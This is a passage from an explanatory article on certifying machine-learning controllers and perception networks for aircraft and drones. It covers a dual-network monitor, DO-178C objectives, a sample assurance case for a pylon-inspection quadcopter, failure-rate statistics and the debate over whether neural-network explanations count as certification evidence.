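For Level C, they ran two networks side by side and tried to make them fail in different ways. The networks had different architectures and programming languages, and different people built them. One trained on images from the FlightGear simulator and the other on images from X-Plane. A monitor accepts a result only if both networks report the same sign in nearly the same place. It measures the overlap between the two rectangles that mark the sign:

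overlap = area inside both rectangles / area inside at least one

The monitor rejects the result if the overlap is below 0.32. For example, two rectangles of equal size that share half their area have an overlap of 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, so the monitor would narrowly accept them. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this threshold so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often both networks make the same mistake, which is the failure the design is meant to prevent.

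They also linked images to written requirements for weather, time of day, distance and airport. This traces the training and test data instead of the weights, and it can reveal gaps that a reviewer would want to find. In the published example, the time-of-day labels cover all 552 images but the weather labels cover at most 480, so at least 72 images seem to have no weather label.

They then analysed 23 of the objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D. They left out those for source code and for supporting work such as planning and quality assurance, which they expected ordinary methods to satisfy. The results were:

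| How they addressed the objective | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Directly | 14 |
| By testing the network model instead of the compiled program | 4 |
| By relying on the two networks and the monitor | 5 |

The last group includes tracing low-level requirements and measuring test coverage, the same two problems as before. It also includes analyzing how data and control pass between software components. According to the detailed comments, ordinary methods would work for this objective but the study didn't apply them. The second network therefore compensates for some missing evidence without supplying it. Both papers present the researchers' own analysis, and neither reports that an authority accepted it.

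Comparing two networks would work less well for flight control, because two controllers can send different commands and both fly the drone safely, whereas two sign readers that disagree can't both be right. A strict comparison would interrupt normal flights, while a loose one could miss dangerous commands. A monitor that checks the drone's state and switches to a trusted controller avoids this problem, and Dmitriev and colleagues plan to study ASTM's run-time assurance standard next.

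*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) aims to reduce certification paperwork. It proposes an assurance profile for each machine-learning system and compares the profile to a nutrition label.

### A sample assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a company wants to inspect electricity pylons on farmland with a quadcopter one metre across. The drone flies below 60 metres at up to 10 m/s, in winds of up to 8 m/s, while a remote pilot watches. An 8 × 8 tanh network with 212 parameters controls the rotors. PX4's ordinary controllers can take over, and a separate device can cut power to the motors. The operation is rated SAIL II.

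The main claim is that the inspections pose an acceptable risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft. Four narrower claims support it:

1. Within the operating region, the network keeps the drone within 2 metres of its planned path.
2. If the drone leaves that region or approaches a limit, the monitor switches to PX4's controllers in time.
3. If both controllers fail, the motor cutoff brings the drone down inside an empty strip 60 metres wide around the flight area.
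4. The software on the drone contains the network that the engineers tested.

Seven kinds of evidence could support the first two claims:

| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't support | What the reviewer should attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation plots | which recorded states each neuron responds to | that the drone stays near its path | whether the flights included gusts, descents and approaches from both sides |
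| Neuron trees | that a simple rule predicts a neuron's activation on new flights | that the neuron causes a manoeuvre | the choice of variables, and whether the rule holds outside ordinary hovering |
| Policy tree | a readable approximation of the commands, with a measured error | that the network flies safely because the tree does | whether the error stays small in unusual states |
| Reachability proof | that the modelled drone stays within 2 metres for the time analysed | that the real drone does, or that it will later | the assumed mass, motor response, sensor error and wind |
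| Simulation statistics | that failures are rarer than a stated rate in the chosen scenarios | that no dangerous group of scenarios exists | the scenario probabilities, and lasting errors such as a weak motor |
| Flight tests | that the real drone completed these flights in these conditions | that rare failures are rare enough | whether the final software flew, and in the worst permitted wind |
| Monitor tests | that the backup took over in time in the cases tested | that the network itself is reliable | shared sensors, switching delays and whether the backup can recover |

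Even after a controller completes 459 simulated 20-second flights without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.8 per flight hour. If every failure meant a loss of control, that would be 180 times the SORA target for SAIL II, which is one per 100 hours. Showing with 99% confidence that the controller meets the target would take about 83,000 flights without a failure, or 460 simulated hours. A computer can simulate these quickly, so the accuracy of the simulator is a bigger obstacle than the number of runs.

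Real flight hours are much more expensive than simulated ones. Fifty hours without a failure would rule out, with 99% confidence, only rates above about one failure in 11 hours. The target rate also covers pilot errors, broken propellers and every other cause, so the network's own failure rate must be lower than the target. Flight tests are therefore more useful for checking the simulator than for measuring the failure rate. Before each test flight, the company could use the simulator to predict the drone's path and motor commands, then investigate any difference that the simulated disturbances can't explain.

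Repeated retraining makes the controller more likely to pass by chance, so the company should also withhold some test scenarios from its own developers. Durand and colleagues recommend the same for image systems, with a separate team holding a certification set that nobody may use for training.

The third claim doesn't depend on the network's weights, but it still needs checking. A drone that loses power at 60 metres takes 3.5 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance. At 10 m/s it travels 35 metres in that time. The strip is 60 metres wide, which leaves 25 metres, so the cutoff could apparently take up to 2.5 seconds.

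That calculation assumes the drone is still flying at its planned speed, but a failed controller might accelerate it. Suppose the drone accelerates sideways at 5 m/s² for one second before the cutoff works. It covers 12.5 metres in that second and another 52.5 metres as it falls, still moving sideways at 15 m/s, so it lands 65 metres away, outside the strip. A reviewer can find this mistake without examining the neural network. The company needs a wider strip, a faster cutoff or a lower flight height.

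The fourth claim is the easiest to support. The company can compare a digital fingerprint of the weights on the drone with that of the tested version. It can then run recorded inputs through both the training program and the drone's software and check that the commands agree. Both programs could contain the same conversion error, so the company should also tilt, lift and turn the real drone to confirm that every input has the correct sign.

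### Whether explanations count as safety evidence

The first three rows of that table contain explanations, and people disagree about whether an authority should ask for them at all.

EASA's approach favours some form of explanation. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes how Proposed Issue 03 separates brief information for operators during flight from technical detail for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. An authority can't foresee every hazard, so it needs people who understand the system well enough to ask useful questions. The altitude controller supports this view, because its activation patterns reveal a dead zone that its barrier proof does not show.

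Durand and colleagues take the opposite position. They write that understanding a model's inner layers might help with development or debugging but is "unnecessary for the certification argument", which should concern the whole system's performance. They compare this to hardware approval, which also depends on performance. They also argue that there are too many network designs to certify individually, and that allowing only interpretable models would give up performance that could make flying safer.

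Some of this reasoning depends on the systems they have in mind, image networks with up to millions of parameters. An 8 × 8 network has a fixed, simple design, and if larger networks fly no better, choosing one small enough to examine doesn't sacrifice performance. Their example network also only detects runways, and conventional software limits and monitors its output. A network that commands the rotors directly lacks these safeguards unless the designer adds them. But their main argument applies to networks of any size. If strong evidence shows that the drone is safe in all the conditions it will meet, knowing what a particular neuron does adds nothing to that evidence.

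Explanations can also make a review worse. A reviewer might ask fewer questions about the wind model or the monitor if they trusted the simple formula that left out the altitude controller's dead zone, or the neuron that was supposed to predict a robot's falls.

The two sides disagree less about accident investigations, where Durand and colleagues accept that explanations could be useful. If the inspection drone hits a pylon, investigators can reproduce every activation and command from a recording of the network's 12 inputs, because the network has no memory. Recording the inputs as 32-bit numbers 100 times a second takes only about 17 megabytes per hour. The investigators can first compare the inputs with other evidence, such as video. If the state estimator placed the drone 2 metres from the pylon when the two were already touching, the network may have responded correctly to a false position.

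If the inputs were right, the investigators can replay the flight in simulation, change one input or silence one neuron at a time, and see what would have prevented the collision. They will often learn more from this than from a label such as "the right-turn neuron". An authority should therefore require at least a complete log and a way to reproduce the network's commands, even if it doesn't ask for an interpretation of the neurons.

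A reviewer can use explanations of how a controller works as a source of tests without treating them as proof of safety. If the company says that one neuron stops fast descents, it should predict what the drone will do with that neuron disabled, then simulate the flight and report the result. If the prediction is wrong, the company misunderstands its controller. If it is right, the reviewer has a reason to trust the explanation, but the company still needs separate evidence that the drone stays within 2 metres of its path.

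Retraining can change what every neuron does. A company that updates its network each month can rerun its simulations and proofs automatically, but someone has to examine the plots and rules again each time. For a low-risk inspection drone, that time may be better spent measuring the motors and testing the cutoff. The case for examining the neurons is stronger when a controller behaves in a way its engineers can't explain, since retraining might hide the cause without removing it.
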